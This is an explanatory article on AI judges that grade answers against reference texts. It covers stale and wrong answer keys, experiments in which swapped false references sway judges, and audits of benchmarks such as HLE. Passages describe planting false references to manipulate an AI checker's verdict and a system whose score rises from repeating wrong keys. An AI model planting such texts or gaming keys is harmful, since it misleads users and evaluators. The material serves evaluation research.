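# When an AI checker's reference text is wrong, outdated or planted

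## How a checker uses a reference, and how the reference can fail

Developers increasingly use one language model, called a judge, to grade the output of another. Judges cost less and work faster than human graders, and they can recognise a right answer in unexpected words, which software that searches for an exact string often misses. In many of these systems, the developer gives the judge a reference, which is a text to treat as the standard of correctness, such as an answer key, an encyclopedia article, a medical record or a company's refund policy. The judge compares the answer being graded, called the candidate, with the reference, so it does not have to work out independently whether the candidate is true.

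This method, called reference-based checking, makes the accuracy of a verdict depend much less on the judge and more on the reference. A judge can follow its instructions perfectly and still return the wrong verdict if the reference is false, outdated, incomplete or slanted, or if somebody planted it to change the outcome.

### Inputs and verdict

A judge J takes a question q, a reference r and a candidate c, and returns a verdict v:

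v = J(q, r, c)

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write the same operation as v = LLM(q, r, c). They define a good verdict as "correct" if c gives the same answer to q as the reference the judge receives, r, and "incorrect" if it does not. Under this rule, the facts affect the verdict only through r, and so only as accurately as the source of r captured them.

In practice J is a model plus a written prompt. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) prints several such prompts in full. The sample question asks which Australian Roger Federer beat to win his first Wimbledon title in 2003. The prompt then gives the reference, Mark Philippoussis in capitals, and the model's response, the same name in ordinary type. The judge must answer with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". A longer version of the prompt adds that the candidate and reference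 match if they mean the same thing in the context of the question, but that the judge should record no match if deciding this would require world knowledge.

Other prompts give the judge more discretion. One in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving information from a model's context into its weights, lets the judge grade an answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which covers refusals and answers too vague to make a factual claim. It also tells the judge to mark a candidate incorrect if it "adds a false claim". A two-word reference cannot settle whether an added claim is false, so the judge has to rely on its parametric knowledge, which is whatever it learned in training and holds in its weights. A judge with a reference therefore rarely just compares the answer with it, and judges sometimes override a reference that contradicts what they learned. Developers can also omit r, as in a prompt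 from *The Future of Facts* (2026) that shows the model only a problem and an answer and asks whether the answer is correct.

### Where references come from and what verdicts do

The simplest kind of reference is a fixed answer key. People write the questions and answers once, and every later judge grades against the same file. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, works this way. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) notes that each SimpleQA question came with at least two web addresses as evidence, from different human raters. A fixed key gives every system the same test, but its answers can become outdated as the world changes.

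A search step can also fetch the reference at the time of checking, and the judge reads whatever it returns. This is common with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and writes its answer from them. The judge often receives the same documents that the answering system used, so a false statement in one of them can produce a false answer and then lead the judge to approve it. The person who asked the question has little chance to intervene. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Context Matter?* that users of a retrieval system have no control over what it retrieves, whereas users who ask for a summary supply the text themselves.

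Finally, the text may come from the operator, the organisation that deploys the judge and chooses its references and instructions. It might be a price list, a set of safety rules or a returns policy. A shop's returns policy sets the return window, at thirty days for example, so it can't be wrong about the window in the way an encyclopedia can be wrong about the length of a river. But the policy can still be out of date, or lack the paragraph on sale items.

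Verdicts have three main uses. Researchers average them into a benchmark score. Companies use them as a filter to block or correct an answer before a user sees it. Developers use them as rewards in training, which makes a model more likely to produce the kind of answer the judge accepts. A wrong verdict is easiest to repair in a benchmark, because researchers can correct the key and regrade the stored answers. In a filter, a wrong verdict affects the user immediately, and if it blocks a true answer, the user may never learn that the answer existed. In training, a wrong verdict changes the model's weights, and the effect can remain even after someone corrects the reference.

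### Faithfulness and factuality

A candidate can earn a good grade for faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied text whether or not the text is true, or for factuality, which is agreement with the world. A precise summary of a false article is faithful but not factual. A true remark is factual, but it is unfaithful if it appears nowhere in the article.

Benchmark builders separate the two. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has one test for whether a model's answer stays grounded in a given document and others for what the model can recall from its own parameters or find with a search tool. Haas and colleagues similarly distinguish recall, which they study, from tests that supply a context. But they describe grounding tests as measuring factuality "with respect to a given context", which is faithfulness in the sense used here, so a reader who sees the word "factual" in this literature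 has to check which property the writer measured.

ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, is designed to treat the supplied text as the standard. Each of its 2,000 items contains a user's request, a context and two responses, and the judge has to pick the better response. Xu and colleagues describe such a context as "typically considered a gold-standard source of knowledge". The judge applies four criteria in order of priority: whether a response was right to answer or decline, faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. If the context does not contain the answer, the system should decline, so the judge should prefer a refusal to a correct answer from the model's own memory.

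One item in the benchmark shows what happens when the rule is applied to an old context. The question asks who has the number one pick in the NBA draft "this year", and the context is an article about the 2015 draft. The better response reports that the Minnesota Timberwolves won the lottery for the first pick in 2015. The worse one also reports this but adds a claim about the Los Angeles Lakers and the 2018 draft, which the context cannot confirm. The ranking is right as a judgement of faithfulness, but neither response is useful to somebody who asks the question in 2026. The benchmark is not designed to test dates, so this is not a defect in it. There are good reasons to want a judge of this kind, since a hospital or a law firm may need every sentence of an answer to be traceable to the file. But it is a mistake to take the judge's approval to mean that the answer is true.

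### The most populous country, four ways

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) found the question "What is the most populated country in the world?" in SelfAware, a question set from 2023 whose answer key gives China. The answer is now India. The U.S. Census Bureau's fact sheet for July 2026, *World Population Day* (2026), lists India ahead of China among the five most populous countries.

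The table shows what happens in 2026 when a judge follows its reference faithfully.

| Reference | Candidate | Verdict | Is the candidate true? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India (true) | India | correct | yes | right verdict |
| India (true) | China | incorrect | no | right verdict |
| China (false) | China | correct | no | false acceptance |
| China (false) | India | incorrect | yes | false rejection |

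With China as the reference, the judge marks the correct answer wrong and the incorrect answer right. Better reading comprehension would not help, because the judge has compared each answer with the reference correctly. Lee and colleagues use the same four pairings in their experiments, with an original and a substituted reference. They define correctness as agreement with the reference, so their scheme would count all four verdicts as good grading.

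A false reference causes errors only when the candidate repeats the false answer or gives the true one. The judge correctly rejects "the United States" whether the reference is "China" or "India". In a filter, a false acceptance sends "China" to the user, while a false rejection holds back "India" or, if the filter also makes corrections, replaces it with "China". In training, these errors reward the model for the old answer and penalise it for the current one.

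In a benchmark the two errors pull the score in opposite directions. Let w be the true answer to each question. The score is the share of candidates that agree with r, and the system's real accuracy is the share that agree with w. Candidates that agree with both, or with neither, affect the two figures equally, which leaves

score − accuracy = share of false acceptances − share of false rejections.

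Suppose that 10 answers in a key of 100 are out of date. A system that gives the old answer to five of those questions and the current answer to the other five gets the correct total score, even though all ten verdicts are wrong. But suppose two systems do equally well on the remaining 90 questions, and one always gives the old answer to the ten while the other always gives the current one. The system with current knowledge should score ten points higher, but it scores ten points lower. An average score that looks accurate is therefore weak evidence that the key is sound.

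### How a reference goes wrong

So far "false" has covered any reference that gives the wrong answer. How the reference became wrong also matters, because it determines who can find out. The judge usually can't tell how it happened. The grading prompt in *Cortex* has slots for a question, a gold target and a predicted answer, but none for the target's date or source. A wrong target of "China" looks the same whether an annotator made a mistake, the correct answer changed or someone planted it.

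Some references are wrong from the start because the writer of the key misread a source or relied on a bad one. Haas and colleagues list incorrect answers among their reasons for rebuilding SimpleQA as a cleaner set of 1,000 questions. To find conflicts, they compared the key with the web pages behind it and with answers from models that could search. They corrected what they could and removed questions on which the sources supported more than one answer. They also fixed answers of the wrong precision, such as a full date where the question asked only for a month and year. Anyone who checks the sources can find errors like these. A judge might catch an error about a famous fact, but it has far less information about the obscure facts that make up most of SimpleQA.

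A stale reference was once correct but no longer applies at the date of the question. The SelfAware key is a borderline example. In a United Nations policy brief, *India overtakes China as the world's most populous country*, Hertog, Gerland and Wilmoth (2023) expected India to pass China in April 2023. They called the date approximate because India had last held a census in 2011. Later UN estimates put India narrowly ahead by July 2022. SelfAware appeared in 2023 with questions from older collections, so its answer was probably correct when first written but out of date by the time the dataset was published. A checker needs the date of the question and a current source to detect a stale reference. A judge whose training data predate the change won't notice the error, because its own outdated knowledge agrees with the reference.

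A recent date on a document doesn't guarantee that its contents are current. *World Population Data by Country and Continent Rank* (Langtree, 2017) lists its last update as 30 August 2026, but still projects that India will become the most populous country by 2028. A search tool that favours recent pages would rate it as current. A careful human reader might become suspicious because the page gives a world population total for 2025 next to a median age for 2016.

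An incomplete reference is accurate but omits something that bears on the verdict, often another acceptable answer. Trivia keys guard against this by listing aliases. One that Thakur and colleagues reproduce has five forms of the cricketer Sunil Gavaskar's name, including "SM Gavaskar" and "Sunny gavaskar". For numbers, a key can give a range, and Haas and colleagues accept anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 for the longitude of Lilongwe. Right answers can also differ by region, as Lee and colleagues observe, so a key with one legal driving age would fail correct answers from elsewhere. Leaving out acceptable answers causes false rejections, and the person whose good answer failed is the most likely to complain. If the reference leaves out an exception, the judge can instead approve a wrong answer. For example, if the refund policy given to the judge lacks its clause on sale items, the judge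 will approve a promise that the shop does not intend to keep, and the people who could spot the error are the staff who know the full policy.

Selection can slant a reference even when every sentence in it is true. If a judge sees only the five most favorable of twenty product reviews, it will correctly find the candidate "customers like it" faithful to the text. Only someone who can see the other fifteen can detect the slant, either the person who selected the reviews or an auditor with access to all twenty. The slant can be unintentional. Haas and colleagues trace the narrow range of sources in SimpleQA to the habits of its human raters, and count 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. The reference answers to those questions could all be correct, as could every verdict based on them, and the average score would still give too much weight to a narrow topic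 in local history.

A planted reference is a false text that someone puts where a checker will use it, in order to change the verdict. The planter might edit a wiki page that a search step is likely to fetch, or slip a document into a company's files. An honest mistake or an old figure often leaves traces, like the mismatched years on the population page, but a planter can give the text a recent date, a confident tone and invented citations. The source's maintainers can check its edit history, and an operator that logs which documents its judge read can compare them with independent ones. The judge has only the text and what it learned in training, and the planter can choose a subject the model learned very little about.

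## Whether a judge follows the reference or its own knowledge

A judge given a false reference may have learned the true answer in training. This is a knowledge conflict, and the judge's adherence is how closely its verdict follows the reference. A judge with complete adherence repeats every error in the reference, but the reference is pointless if the judge ignores it and grades from memory. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, most judges fell between these extremes. Where a judge falls depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and how absurd the false reference looks.

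### The swapped-reference experiment

Lee and colleagues measured how well judges adhere to the reference by replacing true references with false ones and having the judges regrade the same answers. They drew 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, a general-knowledge set, PopQA, which has mostly "who" questions, and SciQ, a science set. Another 452 came from FreshQA, which labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. Each question had its original reference and a false one, and GPT-4o wrote a candidate answer in full sentences to match each reference. Pairing each candidate with each reference gives the same four combinations as in the China and India example. A verdict counts as right if it follows the reference.

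The researchers created the false references with several kinds of swap. A random swap used an answer of the same type from elsewhere in the question set. For the best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, it replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. A plausible swap used a wrong answer that GPT-5 wrote to look reasonable, in this case another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. A popularity swap used one of the 50 most viewed or 50 least viewed people in PopQA, by Wikipedia traffic, and in one case made Dwayne Johnson the star of *The Elephant Man*. For these three swaps, the researchers kept only false references that contradicted the judges' own answers. The evaluator-knowledge swap instead took questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the key and made that answer the reference.

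The main measure is a gap:

gap = accuracy with the original reference − accuracy with the swapped reference

Each accuracy averages the results for the matching and the non-matching candidate. A gap near zero means the judge follows a false reference as reliably as a true one.

Lee and colleagues tested thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, using the grading prompt that OpenAI published with SimpleQA. The table gives percentages for eight of these judges on SciQ with random swaps. The last two columns split the accuracy under the false reference into its two parts.

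| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, false reference | Accepts the false answer | Rejects the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 32.1 | 81.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
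| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 23.1 |

(The two parts for the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B average 84.5%, slightly below the published total.)

GPT-4o and Qwen-3-30B lost about half their accuracy when the reference answer was false. The version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before it answers lost 13.8 points, and GPT-5 lost only 2.3. GPT-5's largest gap on any question set was 2.8 points, although Lee and colleagues describe the drop as substantial for all judges. Size alone did not help, since with random swaps on NQ-Open the gap was 23.7 points for Qwen-2.5-7B and 30.4 for the larger Qwen-2.5-32B.

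Plausible swaps usually produced much smaller gaps than random swaps. On SciQ, plausible swaps lowered GPT-4o's score by 22.0 points and Llama-3.3-70B's by 13.2, while random swaps had lowered Llama-3.3-70B's by 59.8. On PopQA, Llama-3.3-70B's score hardly changed, from 97.1% to 96.9%.

### What a score of 50% means

A judge can score 50% on a two-way choice by applying a consistent rule as well as by guessing. Suppose the reference is false, and the judge grades one true answer and one false answer that matches the reference. Verdicts are scored against the reference, so a judge that follows it scores 100%. A judge that grades purely from memory scores 0%, because it accepts the true answer and rejects the false one. A judge that accepts an answer only if it agrees with both the reference and the judge's own knowledge rejects both answers and scores 50%. A judge that accepts an answer if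 it agrees with either one accepts both answers and also scores 50%.

GPT-4o and Qwen-3-30B behaved roughly like judges that accept an answer only if it agrees with both the reference and their own knowledge. GPT-4o rejected 86% of the false answers, which matched the reference, and 85.5% of the true answers, which did not. The small reasoning model, Qwen-3-4B, did nearly the reverse, accepting 92.7% of the false answers and 76% of the true ones. Qwen-2.5-72B had the lowest score in the table, so it came closest to grading from its own knowledge. It accepted 77% of the true answers, but also 47% of the false ones.

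Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to judges relying too much on what they learned in training and disregarding the reference. The breakdown for GPT-4o supports a narrower claim, that its own knowledge often led it to reject answers the reference supported but seldom led it to accept answers the reference contradicted.

### Evidence that the judge's knowledge is the cause

The gap tended to be larger where a judge was likely to know more. Most judges had their largest gaps on SciQ, which asks about settled science that appears often in training data. In the popularity test, every judge had a larger gap when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. A model has learned enough about Dwayne Johnson to rule him out as the Elephant Man, but may have learned almost nothing about Izumi Iimura, one of the obscure names.

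The same pattern appears in FreshQA, where gaps were larger for facts that never change and small for facts that change fast. Lee and colleagues suggest that models have weaker knowledge of fast-changing facts. That is plausible, since the training data may contain several successive answers to such a question, with none standing out. The pattern means that a judge most readily follows the reference over its own knowledge on the questions whose references are most likely to be out of date.

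The evaluator-knowledge test is harder to interpret. When the judge's own answer became the reference, the gap on NQ-Open almost disappeared, and Lee and colleagues conclude that judges can follow the grading procedure when the reference agrees with what they believe. The result shows that swapping a reference is not enough to cause errors. But the original reference contradicted the judge's answer on these questions, so a judge that always preferred its own answer should have graded worse with the original than with the swap. It graded about equally well with both. Perhaps the judges had got these questions wrong because they knew little about them, and so accepted whichever reference they were given.

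If knowledge causes the gap, a judge should follow a false reference closely when it cannot know the answer. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, tested this in a different setting. Their judges check the values that an AI agent puts into a software call, such as the ID number of a rental car, which no model could have learned in training. In references that named the correct value, the researchers replaced it with a wrong one and left the rest of the text unchanged. When the wrong values were errors that real models had made, the four judges accepted correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often.

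In another set of calls, Ma and colleagues generated the wrong values with a mechanical rule, and the judges rarely accepted them before the change. The false reference raised acceptance of these wrong values by at most 20 points, but it lowered acceptance of the correct values by 26 to 73 points for three of the four judges. As with GPT-4o on SciQ, a false reference can often make a judge reject a correct answer even when it cannot make the judge accept an unlikely wrong one.

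Low adherence can also occur simply because the judge doesn't track its instructions well. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria in medical grading rubrics and asked Qwen2.5-7B to grade the same answers again. Its verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. Prior medical knowledge might explain some of this, but the judge also changed its verdict in only 37.7% of cases when the researchers kept the rubric and replaced an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, a model of the same family and size scored 99.5% on SciQ with true references, so the difficulty seems to lie in applying a long criterion to a long answer.

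### Whether prompting raises adherence

An operator who wants the judge to follow the reference can try telling it to. Lee and colleagues tested several prompts on GPT-4o. The table shows the gap in percentage points, and a smaller gap means the judge followed the reference more closely.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
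| Explicit order to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

Explicitly telling the judge that the reference might differ from its own knowledge, and forbidding it to use that knowledge, narrowed every gap without eliminating any. Worked examples made little difference, and on SciQ they made results for plausible swaps slightly worse.

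On SciQ, step-by-step reasoning widened the gap for random swaps from 48.7 to 66.2 points but narrowed it for plausible swaps from 22.0 to 17.8. To explain the wider gap, the researchers read 50 cases with random swaps in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the judge wrote that the reference contradicted its own knowledge. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the false reference was the actor Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the answer should be Shere Khan and rejected the candidate that matched the reference. Because the researchers picked only cases that had gone wrong, the sample shows how the failure happens but not how common it is. On PopQA, reasoning narrowed the gap for random swaps, so its effect depends on the questions as well as the type of swap.

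The standard prompt may be part of the problem, because it permits hedged answers only if "the response contains no incorrect information or contradictions". A judge could use that sentence to justify rejecting Bing Russell because he is not in the book. The explicit order left the sentence in place and added an instruction that conflicts with it. Wording matters: with an older grading prompt from other researchers, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ reached 74.3 points for random swaps and 44.0 for plausible ones. An adherence figure therefore applies only to a model with a particular prompt, and an operator who changes the prompt has to measure adherence again.

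### When overriding the reference helps

Lee and colleagues count every override of the reference as a failure. This makes sense if the reference is newer than the judge's training data, or if it is a rule set by the operator, such as a shop's return window. A judge should not correct that rule based on what it has learned about other shops. But if the reference is wrong, an override can stop a false answer from passing.

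How much a judge's own knowledge protects against a wrong reference depends on the error. With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o accepted only 14.0% of the false answers. With plausible swaps, it accepted 60.5% of the false answers and rejected 93.7% of the true ones, so its knowledge did almost nothing to help a system that answered correctly when the key was wrong. Mistakes in real keys are probably more like the plausible swaps, since an annotator who misreads a source usually writes down something reasonable.

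Judges also override the reference in ordinary grading, where nobody has planted a wrong answer. For *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a study of how models handle ambiguous questions, researchers checked 30 verdicts by Gemini-2.5-Flash by hand and found one error, an override. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The reference assumed one meaning, while the candidate took the question to be about the characters in the story and answered that they have no names. The judge accepted this answer although it did not match the reference. That broke the grading rules, but the researchers found the candidate's answer hard to fault.

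### Whether stronger judges follow more closely

GPT-5's small gap suggests that stronger judges may follow references more closely, which would make them more likely to be misled by bad ones. With plausible swaps on SciQ, GPT-5 accepted 99.8% of the false answers and rejected 96.4% of the true ones. With random swaps on SciQ, accuracy rose from 49.8% for GPT-4o to 56.7% for GPT-4.1 and 95.3% for GPT-5. The reasoning versions of the two Qwen-3 models also had smaller gaps there than the ordinary versions, though the 4B model's gap fell only from 44.3 points to 40.0.

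This is weak evidence for a general rule. Only one of the thirteen judges almost always followed false references, and GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides strength, including how its developers trained it to reason and follow instructions.

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. Five models marked 1,151 answers by GPT-3.5 to school and university textbook questions in physics. Each model marked the answers with no solution, with the correct solution and with a false one. The researchers made the false solutions by, for example, flipping a sign or multiplying the result by ten. The table gives the average difference between the model's mark and the human mark, as a fraction of the marks available.

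| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |

Every judge did better with a correct solution than with none, and far worse with a false one. The judges could mark these answers reasonably well unaided, but a false solution still swayed them, though not completely. On the 652 answers that human markers gave full marks, the average error with a false solution ranged from about 0.29 to 0.60. If the judges had followed the false solution completely, it would have been close to 1. The marks also kept much of their rank order. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rank correlation with the human marks fell from 0.845 with no solution to 0.744 with a false one.

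Skill at marking physics does not explain why false solutions hurt some models' marking more than others'. Gemini 3 Pro marked most accurately without a solution, and its marking worsened least with a false one. Grok 4.1 was second most accurate without a solution, but its marking worsened most. The prompt allowed credit for a clearly correct alternative method, which may have reduced the effect of the false solutions. Yeadon and colleagues also had the models return a mark without first writing out any reasoning, so these figures may not hold for judges that reason at length.

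Newer judges can also defer to a false statement in the question. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models grade university-level proofs, includes problems that ask for a proof of a false statement. On one problem, the human graders gave zero to solutions that didn't point out the error, while GPT-5.2 Pro gave 0.9 out of 1 and called the argument sound. On another, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview took marks off a solution that correctly refuted the claim, reasoning that the question probably called for a proof.

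Results differ for models that answer questions instead of grading answers. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models documents that contradicted facts the models had reliably got right. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often, while Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like the open-weight models. The five models mostly adopted plausible falsehoods and mostly resisted blatant ones, which matches the difference between plausible and random swaps. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their answers. If judges do the same, an operator who sees only "correct" or "incorrect" would not know that the judge had noticed a conflict.

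The form of the reference probably matters too. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two older experiments on question answering. Models kept their own answer 47% of the time when researchers had only swapped a name in a passage, but followed the passage 96% of the time when it argued fluently for the false answer. The swapped references used by Lee and colleagues are bare names and terms without any argument, so a judge that reads whole retrieved documents may well follow its reference more closely than their figures suggest.

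### Verdicts that outlast the evidence

A fact-checking model should base its verdict on the evidence it receives, but a correct verdict does not show that it did. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this by removing the evidence. The model reads a claim and a set of sentences, decides whether the sentences support the claim, refute it or give too little information, and cites the sentences it used. The researchers then delete the cited sentences and ask again, for four rounds. Once the evidence is gone, the model should answer that it has too little information.

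Their main score compares accuracy before the first deletion, a₀, with accuracy after it, a₁, where a verdict still counts as accurate if it gives the original label:

immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁ / a₀

A score of 100% means the model dropped every correct verdict as soon as its evidence was removed. On FEVER, a large set of claims with evidence from Wikipedia, Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.8%, GPT-4o-mini 54.9% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 75.2%. Llama therefore kept more than half of its correct verdicts after losing the sentences it had cited for them, and about a third after four rounds.

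Deng and colleagues attribute this to parametric knowledge. They found that the model's internal state drifted toward the state it has when it judges a claim with no evidence. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been justified, though, because a passage often contains several sentences that support the same claim, and the model may cite only one. Sensitivity rose over the later rounds, which fits this explanation.

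Ordinary fine-tuning made the problem much worse. After training on claims paired with their evidence, Llama reached 96.2% accuracy on FEVER, but its sensitivity fell to 10.8%. Memory may not be the main reason. The training data left out claims with too little evidence, so the model may have learned never to answer that the evidence is insufficient.

The researchers' remedy, a training method called REAL, shows the model each claim twice. One copy comes with the full set of sentences S, and the target is the correct label l and its evidence E. The other copy comes without that evidence, and the target is "not enough information" (NEI) with no citation. Training minimises

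loss = −log P(l, E | claim, S) − log P(NEI, no citation | claim, S without E)

The second term penalises the model for keeping its verdict after the evidence is deleted. This works only if all the relevant sentences are deleted, so the researchers had three other models search each passage for evidence that the human annotators had missed. REAL raised Llama's sensitivity on FEVER to 99.1%, with 95.7% accuracy. On three sets of claims that the model had not trained on, about science, climate and COVID-19, sensitivity was between 92% and 96%. Accuracy on the climate claims was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the correct answers lost with REAL may have come from the model's memory.

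REAL teaches a model to abstain when evidence is missing. Its experiments removed evidence but did not falsify it, so they do not show how the trained model handles a false sentence in its documents. A checker that relies more on its documents has less reason to reject a false sentence in them.

### Correct references that mislead

Judges can also misuse a sound reference by rewarding answers for resembling it. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the ComplexEval benchmark to measure this. Its basic part has 1,056 pairs of responses to tasks such as coding, translation and open questions, and the judge scores both responses in each pair. Another model then edited the weaker response to look more like the reference or to suit the grading rubric, without changing its meaning.

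On unedited pairs, a reference raised the accuracy of all six judges. DeepSeek-V3, for example, rose from 69.2% to 74.0%. On edited pairs, the reference lowered the accuracy of all six, but by less than two points for five of them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell the most, from 64.3% to 59.8%. Most of the lost accuracy came from the edits themselves, which made the judges less accurate even without a reference.

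The more demanding part of ComplexEval uses 400 responses in Olympiad mathematics, creative writing and role-play, with references written by people. In the mathematics task, the judge must find the error in a solution. When the researchers rewrote solutions to follow the official approach more closely, QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, missed errors it had previously found in 47% of cases, compared with 11% without the change. Li and colleagues call this solution fixation, in which a judge favours the reference's method and penalises valid alternatives. They argue that reasoning models are more vulnerable because a longer chain of reasoning returns to the reference more often. But GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, did worst in mathematics when the edits copied only the reference's format, with a failure rate of 55%.

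These errors are most likely on tasks with many good answers, where the reference is only one of them. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) varied what judges saw on seven public benchmarks and found that a reference helped on questions with a single answer. For news summaries, the judge did better when it could read the original article, but also giving it a correct reference summary removed most of that improvement.

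## Answer keys that are wrong

Audits in 2026 found wrong answers in the keys of several widely used benchmarks, including keys that experts wrote. The effect on a system's score depends on how many answers in the key are wrong and how often the system's own mistakes match them.

### How a wrong key distorts a score

Let p be a system's true accuracy, ε the share of questions with a wrong key, and m the chance that a wrong answer to one of those questions matches the wrong key. Assume that the system is equally accurate on questions with correct and wrong keys, and that the judge always follows the key. Lee and colleagues treat always following the key as ideal behaviour, and GPT-5 came close to it in their tests.

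On the sound questions, the judge accepts the right answers, which adds (1 − ε)p to the score. On the faulty questions, it rejects every right answer and accepts a wrong one only if it matches the key, which adds ε(1 − p)m. Together these give

score = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)m

With p = 0.95, ε = 0.08 and m = 0.3, the score is 0.874 + 0.0012, or about 87.5%, so a system that gets 5% of answers wrong appears to get about 12.5% wrong.

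The loss grows as systems improve, because better systems have more right answers for the judge to reject. With the same key, a system with a true accuracy of 50% scores 47.2%, losing less than three points. A perfect system scores 92%, and its developers might spend months trying to recover the missing eight points.

If these assumptions hold for every system, the errors lower all the scores but don't change the ranking. A true gap of five points is measured as about 4.5. The ranking can be wrong when one system repeats the wrong keys more often than others. This could happen if its training data included the benchmark or shared its errors, or if its developers rewarded it for matching the same key. In the table, system A is the one from the calculation above. System B is right on 90% of the sound questions and repeats the key on every faulty one.

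| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on sound questions | 95% | 90% |
| Right on faulty questions | 95% | 0% |
| Matches the wrong key on faulty questions | 1.5% | 100% |
| True accuracy | 95.0% | 82.8% |
| Score | 87.5% | 90.8% |

System B ranks first although its true accuracy is more than twelve points lower. Its score alone doesn't look suspicious, because an honest system could score up to 92% on this key.

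### What experts find when they recheck a key

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions across many academic subjects, and developers often cite it as evidence of a model's reasoning ability. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the whole set in two stages. In the first, outside experts separately assessed each question, its answer and its worked solution, and several models attempted the question eight times. Internal reviewers weighed this evidence and passed 668 items unchanged. In the second, two independent expert teams proposed repairs to items that looked fixable, models suggested others, and internal experts chose or combined them to produce 1,143 revised items. The other 689 remain uncertain because settling them requires specialist knowledge, outside sources or assumptions that the reviewers did not have.

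Not all of the 1,143 revisions corrected the key. Some changed only the worked solution, which does not affect the usual HLE score, and others fixed the question. Defective answers were usually incorrect rather than vague or incomplete. In biology and medicine, 97% of them were incorrect.

One answer key was wrong about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was what the acceptance rate would be if the same model did both jobs. The key gave a rate below 1, because of small numerical differences between hardware operations. In the algorithm, the chance of accepting a word is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it, capped at 1, so the rate is exactly 1 when the models are identical.

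Zhai and colleagues then ran current models on the text-only questions, before and after the revision. Most gained 7 to 10 percentage points overall. On items with a revised question or answer, the gains were roughly 30 to 40 points, and GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. The ratio of the overall gain to the gain on revised items implies that these items made up about a quarter of the text-only set. The models' ranking on the full set barely changed, but on the revised items GPT-5.2 moved from third to first.

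The wrong keys had also made models look overconfident. HLE compares each model's stated confidence with its results, so a faulty key makes a confident correct answer count as a confident error. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the revised items.

The size of these gains partly reflects how the items were chosen. Experts could review a question again if strong models repeatedly failed it, so the revised set probably contains more questions on which the models had scored badly. Models also suggested some of the new answers, which could bias the key towards answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk but does not remove it.

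For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had faculty members and graduate researchers audit six physics benchmarks. The experts sorted apparent failures into real mistakes by the model, correct answers that the grader had rejected, and faults in the question or key. On the three benchmarks built from public exercises and exams, they attributed only four of 152 audited failures to the model.

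Many of the other errors came from the grader. In PHYBench, for example, the key gave the tension in a rope as √6P/18, and the grading software gave no credit for the equivalent P/(3√6). Correcting the key would not have helped, so the corrected evaluation used a language-model judge instead.

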